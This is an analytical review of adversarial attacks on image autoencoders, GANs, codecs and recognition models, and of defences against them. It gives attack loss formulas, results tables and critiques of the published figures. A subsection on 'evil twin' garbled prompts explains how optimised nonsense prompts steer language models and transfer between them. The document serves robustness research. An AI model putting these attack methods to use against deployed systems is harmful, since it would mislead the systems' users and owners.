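To explore these pre-images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier from an invertible network, which maps an image to an equally long list of numbers and can map any such list back to an image. One number per class serves as that class's score, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all 1,000 class probabilities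 stayed the same while the content of the picture changed completely.

The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard classifier. Its first guess was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet test images, against 30.4% for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues also used gradient descent to find approximate matches on a much deeper standard network, so the weakness does not come from invertibility. On MNIST, the ignored numbers held enough information to identify the digits, since a second classifier that received only those numbers had a test error of 0.34%, against 0.39% for the original classifier.

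Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss for classifiers, which rewards a correct label but gives no further reward for using a second clue. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the label. A standard network made no training errors, but when they removed the pixel from the test images, it got 73.8% of them wrong, although the digits were still there. In the terms of Tang and colleagues, the pixel had become an unnecessary feature and the shape of the digit a missing one. Jacobsen and colleagues also proposed a training loss that penalises a network for ignoring features like the digit's shape.

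The explanation does not apply directly to autoencoders. A reconstruction loss penalises every visible difference between input and output, so an autoencoder trained on digits must preserve their shapes to keep this loss low. Training does not require it to do the same for images unlike its training data.

### When distance and meaning disagree

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the usual defences face a dilemma. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. Pixel distance is not aligned, because for some x there is an input x₁ that has the same label as x but is farther from it than x₂, the nearest input with a different valid label. Let ε* be the distance from x to x₂, and suppose engineers train a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a radius ε of x.

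- If ε is at most ε*, the training says nothing about x₁, and the classifier may get it wrong. That is an error of excessive sensitivity.
- If ε is greater than ε*, then x₂ lies inside the radius. A classifier that meets its training goal gives x₂ the label of x, which is an error of excessive invariance.

The second error is certain but the first is only possible, so the argument does not prove that robustness within a small radius causes any harm.

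A better distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given an aligned distance and one example of each class, a program could label every input correctly by finding the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance that is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

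They then tested existing defences on MNIST. For each original digit, their program took a training digit of another class, rotated and shifted it to fit the original, and changed the original to look more like it. One version changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average. Another could change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people labelled the altered images, and an image counted as a success if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label.

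By this count, the few-pixel attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images. That figure is doubtful, because adding the 34 images that kept their label and the 18 without agreement gives 107. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which describes the same experiment, gives 48 in its text, which brings the total to 100. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the program succeeded on 37% of images and hand-made changes succeeded on 88%.

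On the successful examples, an undefended network's output matched the new human label in 80% of the few-pixel cases and 33% of the cases with changes of up to 0.3. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 56% and 0%. But this comparison depends heavily on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper matched the new label in only 54% and 0% of cases, about the same as the defended network.

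A more controlled experiment by Tramèr and colleagues gives better support. They trained one architecture to withstand changes up to a set limit, which they varied from 0 to 0.4, and the models trained with larger limits agreed less with people. Even limits below 0.1 did some harm compared with no defence, which doesn't follow from the theoretical argument.

Another classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 examples from the program with changes of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%, about the level of guessing. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people would now label differently.

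A classifier can withstand changes to its input yet miss ones that alter the true label, because some features predict the label and are hard to disturb but don't determine it. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an "8" in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues construct an artificial task in which one feature, equal to ½ or −½, determines the true label, and a second feature, equal to 1 or −1, almost always agrees with it in the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands any change of up to 0.99, but a change of just over ½ to the first feature reverses the true label without affecting the classifier's answer. Robust training can therefore favour a feature that is hard to disturb over the one that determines the label.

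These results concern final labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others that found the opposite for internal representations. In robust classifiers, it was hard to find two inputs with different meanings and similar representations. An autoencoder's code is also a representation, so robust training might reduce such collisions in autoencoders. The trade-off on MNIST labels does not prove that autoencoders have a similar one.

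### Later work on the trade-off

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a classifier can learn to resist both attacks when trained on both. It uses a small MNIST network, with 500 invariance-based examples for training and the 100 hand-made examples of Tramèr and colleagues for testing. Each figure below is the percentage of images the network labelled correctly.

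| Training | Ordinary digits | Small changes | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits only | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Added small changes | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Small changes first, then invariance-based examples | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at the same time | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

The first two rows confirm the trade-off, and the last shows that it is less severe when the network trains on both kinds of example together. The results fluctuated during training, and at one point the network reached 87% and 76%, but no version exceeded the undefended network's 80% on invariance-based examples. Training on these examples therefore restored only part of the resistance lost through the Type II defence.

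The effect of further training depended heavily on the labels. The attack program gives an altered digit the label of the starting input, but Rauter and colleagues found that it does not determine labels correctly. They therefore asked ten people to label 500 of its examples and took the most common answer for each. When they further trained the undefended network, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9% with the program's labels but stayed at 95.0% with the human labels. They worked with one small network and one data set and call for tests on others.

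*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) argues that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy partly because it leaves the model responding too little to perturbations. It proposes a training objective that encourages a smooth, nearly proportional response, which in Lipschitz terms is neither steep nor flat. This agrees with the rest of this account, but the paper addresses the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to small changes, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

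### Where the two attacks overlap

The two types overlap. Suppose an attacker slightly alters an "8" so that a classifier labels it "3". Compared with the original "8", the altered image is a Type II attack. It is also a Type I example when compared with any ordinary "3" that the classifier recognises, because the two images are clearly different but get the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the difference as a change of reference point. The same holds for an autoencoder: if a small change to image a makes the output match that of another image b, the altered image and b are different inputs with the same output.

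Tang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the attacker in this case needs a second example to start from, whereas under their definition the attacker generates x′ from the original alone. This reply is weak because Sun and colleagues' two conditions for generative models concern only the pair of inputs, and ordinary pictures of an "8" are easy to obtain. A defender who receives the altered image has the same problem whichever picture the attacker started from.

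Their broader claim, that one defence does not cover both attacks, survives the objection. Let D be the distance between the outputs for two real images a and b. By the triangle inequality, an altered version of a whose output comes within ξ of b's must lie at least

(D − ξ)/L

away from a. Lowering L therefore pushes collisions with b farther from every real image whose output differs clearly from b's. If D stays the same, this is a real gain, because it rules out Type I examples that are slight alterations of other real images. It does nothing about static that lies far from all real images.

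Resistance to large changes protects against small ones more than the reverse. If no two clearly different inputs give similar outputs, a small change to an input a can't reproduce the output of a clearly different input b. A small change could still succeed if the attacker only wants to spoil the output, not to produce a particular one. Tang and colleagues' retraining experiments are broadly consistent with this asymmetry.

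### Wanted and unwanted invariance

Engineers train a denoising autoencoder to turn many noisy versions of a picture into the same clean one, so they want some different inputs to give the same output.

A distance threshold can't separate wanted collisions from unwanted ones. Suppose speckle flips 39 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white digit. Most people would still read the digit easily, but the speckled image has an RMSD of 0.223 from the clean one, which is more than the average input distance of 0.213 in Sun and colleagues' latent-code attack on MNIST. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, changing about 26 well-chosen pixels was often enough to change a digit's meaning, and that many pixels can produce an RMSD of at most 0.182. Any threshold low enough to catch that change of meaning would also count removing the speckle as a successful attack.

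Even a very simple noise filter can remove differences that matter along with the noise. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This step removes most small disturbances, which makes the classifier very robust to them. But it can also remove a faint stroke, and the researchers show pairs of images that a person reads as a "1" and a "4" but that become identical after this step.

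Only an oracle can decide which differences matter, and for an autoencoder the answer depends on how it is used. A photographer may want bright specks removed from a night picture, but an astronomer may be looking for them. Engineers therefore have to state which changes the model should remove before they train or test a defence. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple form of this by adding small rotations and shifts, which they treated as never changing a digit's meaning, to robust training. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

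## Attack experiments on autoencoders, GANs and newer models

Sun and colleagues appear to have run the only published experiments that directly test a Type I attack on generative models. They attacked VAEs trained on three image datasets and a StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces, and they counted every attack as a success. Other researchers have found related failures in image codecs, recognition models and language models, although each group gave the attacker a somewhat different task.

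### How the search works

The attacker's program changes the original in small steps, each of which lowers a number called the loss. The attacker can make the change in three places, and each place has its own loss.

In the first attack, the program alters the pixels directly. The loss is

L = ‖d(e(x)) − x₀‖ − λ‖x − x₀‖,

where x₀ is the original, x is the image under attack and λ is a positive constant. The first term falls as the output comes closer to the original. The second lowers the loss as the input moves away from it. The resulting input looks like random noise.

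In the second attack, the program alters a latent code z. The decoder turns z into a picture d(z), and the attacker submits that picture to the VAE. The loss is

L = ‖d(e(d(z))) − d(e(x₀))‖ + λ·max(0, ε − ‖z − e(x₀)‖).

The last term penalizes z for being closer than ε to the original's code and is zero beyond that distance. It therefore pushes z out to ε but no further, so z stays in a region that the decoder handles well. The resulting input is a decoded picture rather than static, which may make it harder to detect.

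The formulas imply that this second attack needs a VAE that is inconsistent with itself. If encoding a decoded picture always gave back the code it came from, so that e(d(z)) = z, the VAE would return the attacker's picture unchanged. The output could then match the original's reconstruction only if the attacker's picture already did.

The third attack alters StyleGAN's intermediate code w. If Gs is the synthesis network and w₀ the original code, the loss is

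L = mean|Gs(w) − Gs(w₀)| + λ·max(0, ε − mean|w − w₀|).

For the VAEs, λ stays constant. For StyleGAN it starts large, so the code moves away quickly and the picture becomes a different person's face. Then λ falls, and the picture returns to the original face while the code stays far away. Write O for the average difference between the pictures and H for the remaining penalty on the code. After each round, the program updates the weight by

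λ ← λ + s(βO − H) + min(H − T, 0),

where s is a step size, β a balancing factor and T a threshold. The last term is zero until the code has moved nearly far enough, and from then on it lowers λ in every round.

Anyone who wants to repeat the attack has to correct the signs in the published formulas first. One copy of the paper has a plus sign in the first loss, so with a positive λ the search would keep the image close to the original. The copy that Sun and colleagues placed in the SigPort repository has the minus sign there, but it also has a minus sign in the second loss, which would draw the code back towards the original. The signs given above produce the attack they describe. The wrong signs are probably printing errors, because the reported distances show that their program did push inputs away.

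The rule for λ has problems too. Sun and colleagues set β to H/O at the start, when the two pictures are identical, so O is zero and β is undefined. The middle term raises λ when the pictures differ a lot, which pushes the code further out when the picture should be returning to the original face. In the rule as printed, only the last term can bring that face back.

### Results on VAEs

The distances below are average RMSDs between the attacked and original inputs, and between their outputs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits. The last column gives each model's ordinary reconstruction error.

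| Data | What the attacker altered | Input distance | Output distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Image | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | Image | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| CelebA | Image | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| MNIST | Latent code | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | Latent code | 0.247 | 0.042 | 0.036 |

The attacks on the image are strong on all three datasets. The two outputs differ by less than the model's ordinary reconstruction error, while the attacked inputs differ from the originals about as much as pure static would. Static with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an RMSD of √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 from any picture in pure black and white, close to the 0.611 on MNIST. The smaller input distances on SVHN and CelebA don't show that more of the original images remains, because a mid-grey pixel can change by at most 0.5, and static has an RMSD of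 only √(1/12) ≈ 0.289 from a uniform mid-grey picture.

The latent-code attack on MNIST is much weaker than its input distance of 0.213 suggests. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the attacked input and the original is at most the sum of three distances: from the attacked input to its own output, from that output to the original's reconstruction, and from that reconstruction to the original. The table gives 0.095 for the second and 0.099 for the third, or 0.194 together. If the attacked digits had the model's average reconstruction error, the VAE needed to change the attacked input by only about 0.02 to account for the rest. Most of the distance could therefore come from imperfect reconstruction and an imperfect match. On SVHN, the same calculation leaves at least 0.169, so the model did turn one picture into a clearly different one.

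For CelebA, Sun and colleagues also used two face recognisers to show that the two reconstructions match in identity as well as in pixels. FaceNet treats two pictures as the same person if their distance is below 1.2, and the average distance was 0.453. For InsightFace, the similarity must be above 0.6, and the average was 0.878.

However, the article does not include a control that scores reconstructions of two different people. A recogniser might also score these as similar, since a VAE often produces blurred faces. The article also reports averages without their spread or the number of images used, and it does not state the two thresholds that define success.

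### Results on StyleGAN

The faces that StyleGAN generated from the original and altered codes differed by an average RMSD of 0.049. The FaceNet distance between them was 0.332 and their InsightFace similarity was 0.923, so both recognisers would classify them as the same person. Blur is less of a concern here because StyleGAN's images are sharp.

It is much less clear how far the codes moved. Sun and colleagues write that the deviations were all above 150%, but their table gives an average of 0.188. If that is a fraction, the average is 18.8%, which is too low for a set of values all above 150%. The sentence may refer only to the faces in the accompanying figure, which would then be far from typical. Or the decimal point may be misplaced, since 1.88 would be 188%.

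The measure itself makes either figure hard to interpret. Its formula is

Dev = (1/n)·‖(w − w₀)/w₀‖ × 100%,

where the program divides each number's change by that number's original value, and n is the length of the code. If all n numbers change by the same proportion r, then Dev equals r/√n and not r. For a code of 512 numbers, a deviation of 18.8% would then mean that each number changed by about 425%, while a deviation of 0.188% would mean about 4%. Numbers near zero can also dominate the result. One that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 1,000%, though this may hardly affect the picture.

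It is also unclear what the attacker controls. A caption in the paper describes w as an 18-dimensional vector, but StyleGAN's w has 512 numbers. The synthesis network has 18 layers, so Sun and colleagues may have altered a separate copy of w for each layer. The mapping network normally gives every layer the same w, so no single z could produce an input whose copies differ. The StyleGAN result is therefore good evidence that different internal codes can give nearly the same face, but weak evidence that a user of a GAN service could exploit this.

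In all these experiments, the attacker has full access to the model. Sun and colleagues do not report whether an input made to attack one model also works on another, and they do not test any defences.

### Image codecs

The attack most similar to theirs is the one on image codecs by Madden and colleagues. It alters a source image until it compresses to exactly the same file as a target image. This output condition is stricter than in Sun and colleagues' experiments, since identical files decode to identical images. The altered image also still looks like the source rather than static, so a person could give it a valid label of its own.

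Rounding gives the search no useful gradient, so the program ignores rounding and reduces the distance between the encoder's raw outputs for the two pictures. After every step, it compresses the altered source and stops if the file matches the target's. When Madden and colleagues let the program change every pixel, the search either failed to get close enough or turned the source into a copy of the target. These codecs largely preserve position, so altering one patch of the input altered the matching patch of the output.

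They solved this with a mask that lets the program change only every third row of pixels. The untouched rows keep the source recognisable, while the changed rows make the encoder's output match the target's values.

They tested two versions of a simple codec, the factorized-prior model, and a more elaborate codec, the scale hyperprior model, which sends a second, smaller code describing the statistics of the first. The figures are the percentages of attacks that produced an identical file for pictures from CelebA, ImageNet and Kodak, in that order. Both factorized-prior versions gave the same results.

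| Quality setting | Factorized prior | Scale hyperprior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest files) | 100, 100, 100 | 19, 5, 33 |
| 2 | 100, 100, 100 | 11, 4, 17 |
| 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 32, 94, 92 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 and above | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Collisions became rarer as the files grew, which is consistent with longer codes discarding less information. But only settings below 5 made files smaller than JPEG's, so the simple codecs were vulnerable at the settings that would justify using them. The attack found no collisions in JPEG.

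Standard algorithms for small-change attacks found no collisions in any codec. One of them, projected gradient descent, could change each pixel by at most 0.1. With a looser limit it succeeded in about 5% of cases, but the resulting pictures had almost nothing in common with the source. An evaluator using only these algorithms would have concluded that the codecs were safe.

On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the attacked pictures scored 0.71 to 0.75 against their sources and 0.11 to 0.18 against their targets, averaged over successes and failures. For successful attacks, the average pixel distance from the target ranged from 0.71 to 1.89. Pixels between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so either these distances use another scale or the altered pixels left the valid range. The published algorithm has no step to keep pixels within that range. If they did leave it, saving the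 picture as an ordinary image file would disturb the match.

Madden and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs the exact model. Collisions carried over between the two factorized-prior versions 90% to 97% of the time, but never between those versions and the hyperprior model, which has a different design. An attacker may therefore need only a close relative of the target codec.

They discovered a defence by accident when they noticed that the attack failed whenever their graphics cards used a faster, lower-precision number format. They then converted some of the codec's internal values or weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers (half precision). At quality setting 1, this cut the attack's success rate to zero for all three models on CelebA and ImageNet.

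This defence has been tested against exact collisions, but it would probably not stop a Type I attack as Sun and colleagues define it. In the accidental case, the distance between the two encoder outputs still became as small as before. The attack failed only at the last step, because tiny rounding differences changed the file. Two slightly different files can still decode to almost the same picture, so the defence could protect a digital signature, where one changed bit matters, while a viewer could still see the wrong image. Madden and colleagues also report no tests against an adaptive attacker, such as one who searches nearby images for one that still matches after the coarser rounding.

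Their theoretical argument points to a more general remedy. They define a contraction constant C as the largest possible value of

‖x − y‖ / ‖f(x) − f(y)‖,

where f is the encoder, and they show that a smaller C limits how far apart colliding images can be. C is 1/α, the inverse of the encoder's lower Lipschitz bound. They suggest looking for encoders with a small C but did not build one. Like a positive α, a finite C is possible for a compressing encoder only on a restricted set of images.

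The paper also proves that colliding images in a conventional codec are at most √2 apart if pixel values follow independent standard normal distributions. This bound barely restricts collisions, because √2 is the typical distance between two unrelated images under the same assumption, so the evidence that JPEG is safer comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

### Encoders inside latent diffusion models

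Many current image generators contain an autoencoder. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion creates or edits a picture in the code space of a VAE, whose decoder then turns the result into pixels. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) describes a version of Stable Diffusion's VAE that encodes the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 image as 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. At every image, there are therefore at least 192,512 independent directions in which the image can change while the code stays the same to first order.

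The theorems give little information about how far an attacker could go in these directions. If we repeat the earlier block construction for this encoder, the Borsuk-Ulam theorem guarantees a colliding pair with an RMSD of only about 0.015. Nobody appears to have published a Type I attack on such an encoder, so the size of the weakness is unknown.

Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, modified these VAEs in a way that makes part of the question easy to answer. They wanted pictures to survive repeated editing, and they were not studying attacks. Their method describes the image in new coordinates and splits these into a reserved part r, with as many numbers as the code, and a retained part that holds everything else. The modified encoder is

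E′(x) = c·r + E(retained image),

where E is the original encoder, c is a fixed number and the retained image is what remains after setting r to zero.

An attacker could exploit this formula without any search. Take the retained part of any picture and the code z of any other picture, and set

r = (z − E(retained image))/c.

The combined image then has exactly the code z. For a 256 by 256 image, the attacker could choose 192,512 of the 196,608 coordinates freely. Libman and colleagues state that some r exists for every code and every retained part, but using this property as an attack is only an inference. The attack might fail in practice because the required r could be large enough to push pixels outside the valid range, and after clipping, the code would no longer be exactly z. Libman and colleagues also chose the reserved coordinates from directions in which ordinary images vary little,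 so a large r might show up as an unusual pattern.

The same modification should also block the attack through the latent code, because it guarantees that encoding a decoded picture returns the code it came from, E′(D′(z)) = z, where D′ is the modified decoder. The model therefore returns any decoded picture unchanged, including the attacker's. If the output must stay within ξ of the original's reconstruction, so must the attacker's picture. This is again reasoning from the formulas, and it holds in exact arithmetic, whereas pixels are rounded to 8 bits when an image is stored. The modification could thus make the model safer against one of Sun and colleagues' attacks and more exposed to another.

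Recent tests of other image encoders mainly use small input changes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies encoders that turn a picture into a list of entries from a fixed codebook. For FuseLIP, a model built on such an encoder, pixel changes of at most 2/255 cut average accuracy from 77.3% to 4.0%. This result doesn't measure how the model responds to large changes.

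### Recognition models

Vision transformers, a common design for recognising images, also produce a short code, usually called an embedding. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied ImageBind, which places pictures, text and other data in one shared space. It turns a picture's 150,528 colour values into 1,024 numbers. They altered one picture until its embedding matched another's, much as in the codec attack but without a mask. The alterations were too small to see, yet ImageBind assigned both pictures to the same class.

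The two types of attack also overlap here. In one variant, Salman and colleagues started from a random image and changed it so that its embedding matched that of a real picture. This is close to Sun and colleagues' example of static that a VAE restores as a "1". Salman and colleagues report that the method worked on every image they tried and on several other transformers, but they show examples, not success rates.

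They also measured how fast the embedding changes in different directions. In 10,000 random directions from the null space of the Jacobian, the embedding hardly changed. In the directions that their matching program followed, it changed about 10,000 times faster. At the same image, a model can therefore be extremely sensitive to changes in some directions and extremely insensitive to changes in others, as the theory allows. These rates are local, so it is still unclear how far an attacker could move in a null direction before the embedding changes noticeably. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) extends the matching method to models that combine text and images.

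ImageBind has no decoder, so these experiments don't directly test a generative model. A decoder trained on its embeddings would produce the same picture for two inputs with identical embeddings. If the embeddings were only close, how much the pictures differed would depend on how sensitive the decoder is to small differences.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, asked whether a classifier's confidence can stay constant along a whole path from one image to another. Their method, level-set traversal, starts from a source image and repeats four steps:

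1. Find the direction from the current image to a target image of another class.
2. Remove the part of that direction that would change the classifier's loss for the source class to first order.
3. Move a short way along what remains, and add a small correction that raises the confidence again.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below that of the source.

They ran it on about 1,000 ImageNet pictures with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images had an average RMSD of 0.008 from their targets, so a picture of a goose could be changed to look like a terrier while the classifier still labeled it a goose. They compared this model and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, with versions of both trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The last two columns give the average confidence in the source class along straight lines from the source to the final images,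 and across triangles between the source and two final images.

| Model | Distance from target | Confidence at source | Along lines | Across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The search ended farther from its targets on both robustly trained models, and on DeiT-S the final images kept visible traces of the source. But the robust ResNet-50's confidence stayed high across much more of the triangles, far outside the small region where it was trained to give a constant answer.

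These paths also distinguish the method from an ordinary small-change attack. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images and slightly altered one image in each pair so that the classifier gave it the other's class. On the straight line between the altered image and the other one, the median confidence fell almost to zero. The two images shared a label but lay in regions that this line did not connect. An attacker can move between two inputs with the same output, as Sun and colleagues' program does, if both lie in one continuous region. Otherwise, the attacker has to find the other region some other way.

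The task is easier than an attack on an autoencoder, because the search has to preserve only the confidence in one class, while an attack on a VAE must preserve an entire picture. If the pictures are the same size as ImageBind's, that leaves 150,527 of the 150,528 directions free at each step. Balasubramanian and colleagues discuss models with many outputs only in theory, and the large regions they found are not an estimate for autoencoders.

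### Language models

The least closely related examples are prompts that look like nonsense but make a language model respond almost as it does to a readable prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions and generated 100 responses to each with the language model Vicuna-7B. A search program then replaced tokens one at a time to find another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. For a request to describe how stars form, the program found a garbled string in which little but "of stars" was readable.

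The Kullback-Leibler divergence measured the match between the two prompts. It is the average difference between the logarithms of a response's probability under each prompt, and it is zero only if both give the same probabilities. For the star prompt it was 4.4, which with natural logarithms means that a typical response was about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt. That is far from an exact collision, but the divergence for a readable paraphrase by GPT-4, which had seen only the responses, was 16.3, a factor of about 12 million. When the search started from GPT-4's paraphrase, its result had a lower divergence than the paraphrase on 92% of the instructions, compared with only 54% from an arbitrary start.

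Many of the garbled prompts also worked on models that the search had not used. With GPT-4 as the judge, 71 of 100 prompts received the top mark for a faithful answer on Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The judge assessed whether the response answered the original instruction, which is a looser test than matching probabilities. The result still goes beyond that of Sun and colleagues, who report no transfer between models.

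The prompts are less meaningless than they look. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 such ten-token prompts for the model Pythia-6.9B. Each produced the same short continuation as a natural prompt when the model always chose the most probable next token. They could delete tokens from 73.2% of the prompts without changing the continuation, removing an average of 2.6 tokens from each of these. The last token could almost never be removed and often led naturally into the continuation. Some other tokens were keywords loosely related to the topic. The researchers discarded failed searches, so these figures don't measure how often the search succeeds.

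They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged, and the average number of such replacements was about 303. Each garbled prompt therefore has many variants that produce the same output. This is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different internal vectors. Choosing the most probable token discards most of the information in those vectors, so prompts with different vectors can produce the same text.

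## Tests of defences built for small perturbations

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no test of any defence against Type I attacks on autoencoders or GANs, and only two works that cite the attack. The survey by Sun, Zhu and colleagues describes it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) cites it in passing and then studies small changes to the latent code. Later work also keeps to small changes. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) defines an adversarial example as a subtle modification, within a fixed limit, that changes the reconstruction as much as possible.

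Sun and colleagues claim that defences against Type II attacks do not help against their own attack. They infer this from the fact that the two attacks exploit different features, and report no experiment. The defences' formulas partly show how they would affect large changes, and one set of retraining tests on classifiers provides direct evidence about the claim.

### Double backpropagation

Three of the four researchers who devised the attack also proposed a defence for autoencoders in the same year, but they tested it only on small changes. Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, start from the observation that ordinary training ignores how steeply the output responds to the input. They borrow a remedy that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991. Training normally uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with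 the weights. Double backpropagation also computes how the loss changes with the input, and adds the squared size of that gradient to the loss:

L = L_rec(G(x), x) + λ₁·L_lat(e(x)) + λ₂·‖∇ₓ L_rec(G(x), x)‖².

Here L_rec is the reconstruction loss, L_lat is the term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Sun, Chen and Huang attribute the method's disappointing results on classifiers to the labels, which change abruptly between classes, so a classifier with small gradients cannot fit them well. They expected the method to work better on autoencoders because reconstructions should change gradually with the input.

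They tested it on a VAE and on several versions of DRAW, a related model that builds its image in steps. For DRAW, they applied the penalty only during the second half of training. For the VAE trained on CelebA, they report that the gradient fell from 131.874 to 7.356 while the reconstruction loss hardly rose, from 2.771 to 2.796. They describe the new gradient as "nearly 1/12" of the original, but it is about 1/18.

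The column headings for models with and without the penalty also seem to be swapped in their tables, because as printed they would mean that the defence increased the gradient and weakened the model. The figures below follow the text instead, and each cell gives the value without the penalty and then with it. Resistance is the area under a curve that relates the size of the input change to the remaining distance between the output and the attacker's target. A larger area means a more resistant model.

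| Model and data | Gradient | Reconstruction loss | Resistance, attack on the code | Resistance, attack on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | 9.535 → 0.051 | 0.238 → 0.319 | 0.304 → 0.550 | 0.277 → 0.447 |
| VAE, CelebA | 133.274 → 7.541 | 2.771 → 2.796 | 0.329 → 0.429 | 0.238 → 0.369 |
| DRAW with attention, MNIST | 10.657 → 0.023 | 0.133 → 0.168 | 0.693 → 0.801 | 0.361 → 0.605 |
| DRAW with attention, CelebA | 1061.100 → 13.992 | 1.875 → 1.813 | 0.934 → 0.946 | 0.232 → 0.310 |

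Resistance to small changes rose in every case, though only slightly for DRAW on CelebA when the attacker targeted the code. Reconstruction worsened more than the CelebA example suggests, since the VAE's reconstruction loss on MNIST rose by about a third.

One observation seems to bear on Type I attacks. On the defended models, Sun, Chen and Huang could bring the output close to a target image only with inputs that already looked like the target. If this held for every possible input, it would also rule out Type I attacks, because any input that produced a "1" would have to look like a "1". But their search did not test that. It minimises

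‖Δx‖ + λ‖G(x₀ + Δx) − x_target‖,

where x₀ is a real image and Δx is the change to it. The search therefore stays near real images and gains nothing by moving away from the target. Static that decodes to the target would score badly even if there were plenty of it.

In another experiment, they built a digit classifier on the defended encoder by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to each class's codes. Small changes found by projected gradient descent lowered its accuracy on MNIST digits only from 95.28% to 93.56%, while that of LeNet, a standard network, fell from 99.37% to 56.64%. When they followed the classifier's gradient to turn a "9" into a "7", the input took on visible features of a "7", whereas an undefended encoder needed only a little noise. However, they report that the altered inputs were still fuzzy and hard to recognise. This is less reassuring, because an image that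 people can hardly read but that a classifier confidently labels "7" is already close to a Type I example.

### What the penalty does to ignored directions

The penalty formula contains the image x twice, as the model's input and as the reconstruction target. Holding the target fixed when computing the gradient gives a different penalty from letting it vary, and Sun, Chen and Huang do not say which their program does.

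Suppose the reconstruction loss is the squared error ‖r‖², where r = G(x) − x. Let J be the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder at x, Jᵀ its transpose and I the identity matrix. If the program holds the target fixed, the penalty is

4‖Jᵀr‖².

If it differentiates the target as well, the penalty is

4‖(J − I)ᵀr‖².

A model that gives the same output for every input has J = 0. Its penalty is zero under the first formula, where the target is fixed, but four times its reconstruction loss under the second, where the target is differentiated. The first penalty therefore favours outputs that do not respond to the input, while the second favours outputs that follow it.

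The simplest example is a model that multiplies a single number x by a factor a. It copies its input perfectly when a = 1 and ignores it when a = 0. The reconstruction loss is (a − 1)²x². With a differentiated target, the penalty is 4(a − 1)⁴x², which is zero only at a = 1. With a fixed target, the penalty is 4a²(a − 1)²x², which is zero at both a = 0 and a = 1 and peaks between them at a = ½. Minimising the fixed-target penalty therefore improves the copying of features that the model already copies fairly well and pushes the model to ignore features it copies weakly.

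The reconstruction loss counteracts that second effect. Calculating the minimum of the combined loss shows that training can get stuck near a = 0 only if λ₂ is greater than 2. At λ₂ = 10, training that starts with a below about 0.47 would end near 0.026. For DRAW, Sun, Chen and Huang set λ₂ to 1, which in this example leaves a = 1 as the only minimum. They also introduce the penalty late in training, when the model has learned most of the features it will use. Their loss function differs from the squared error, so these thresholds do not apply to it exactly.

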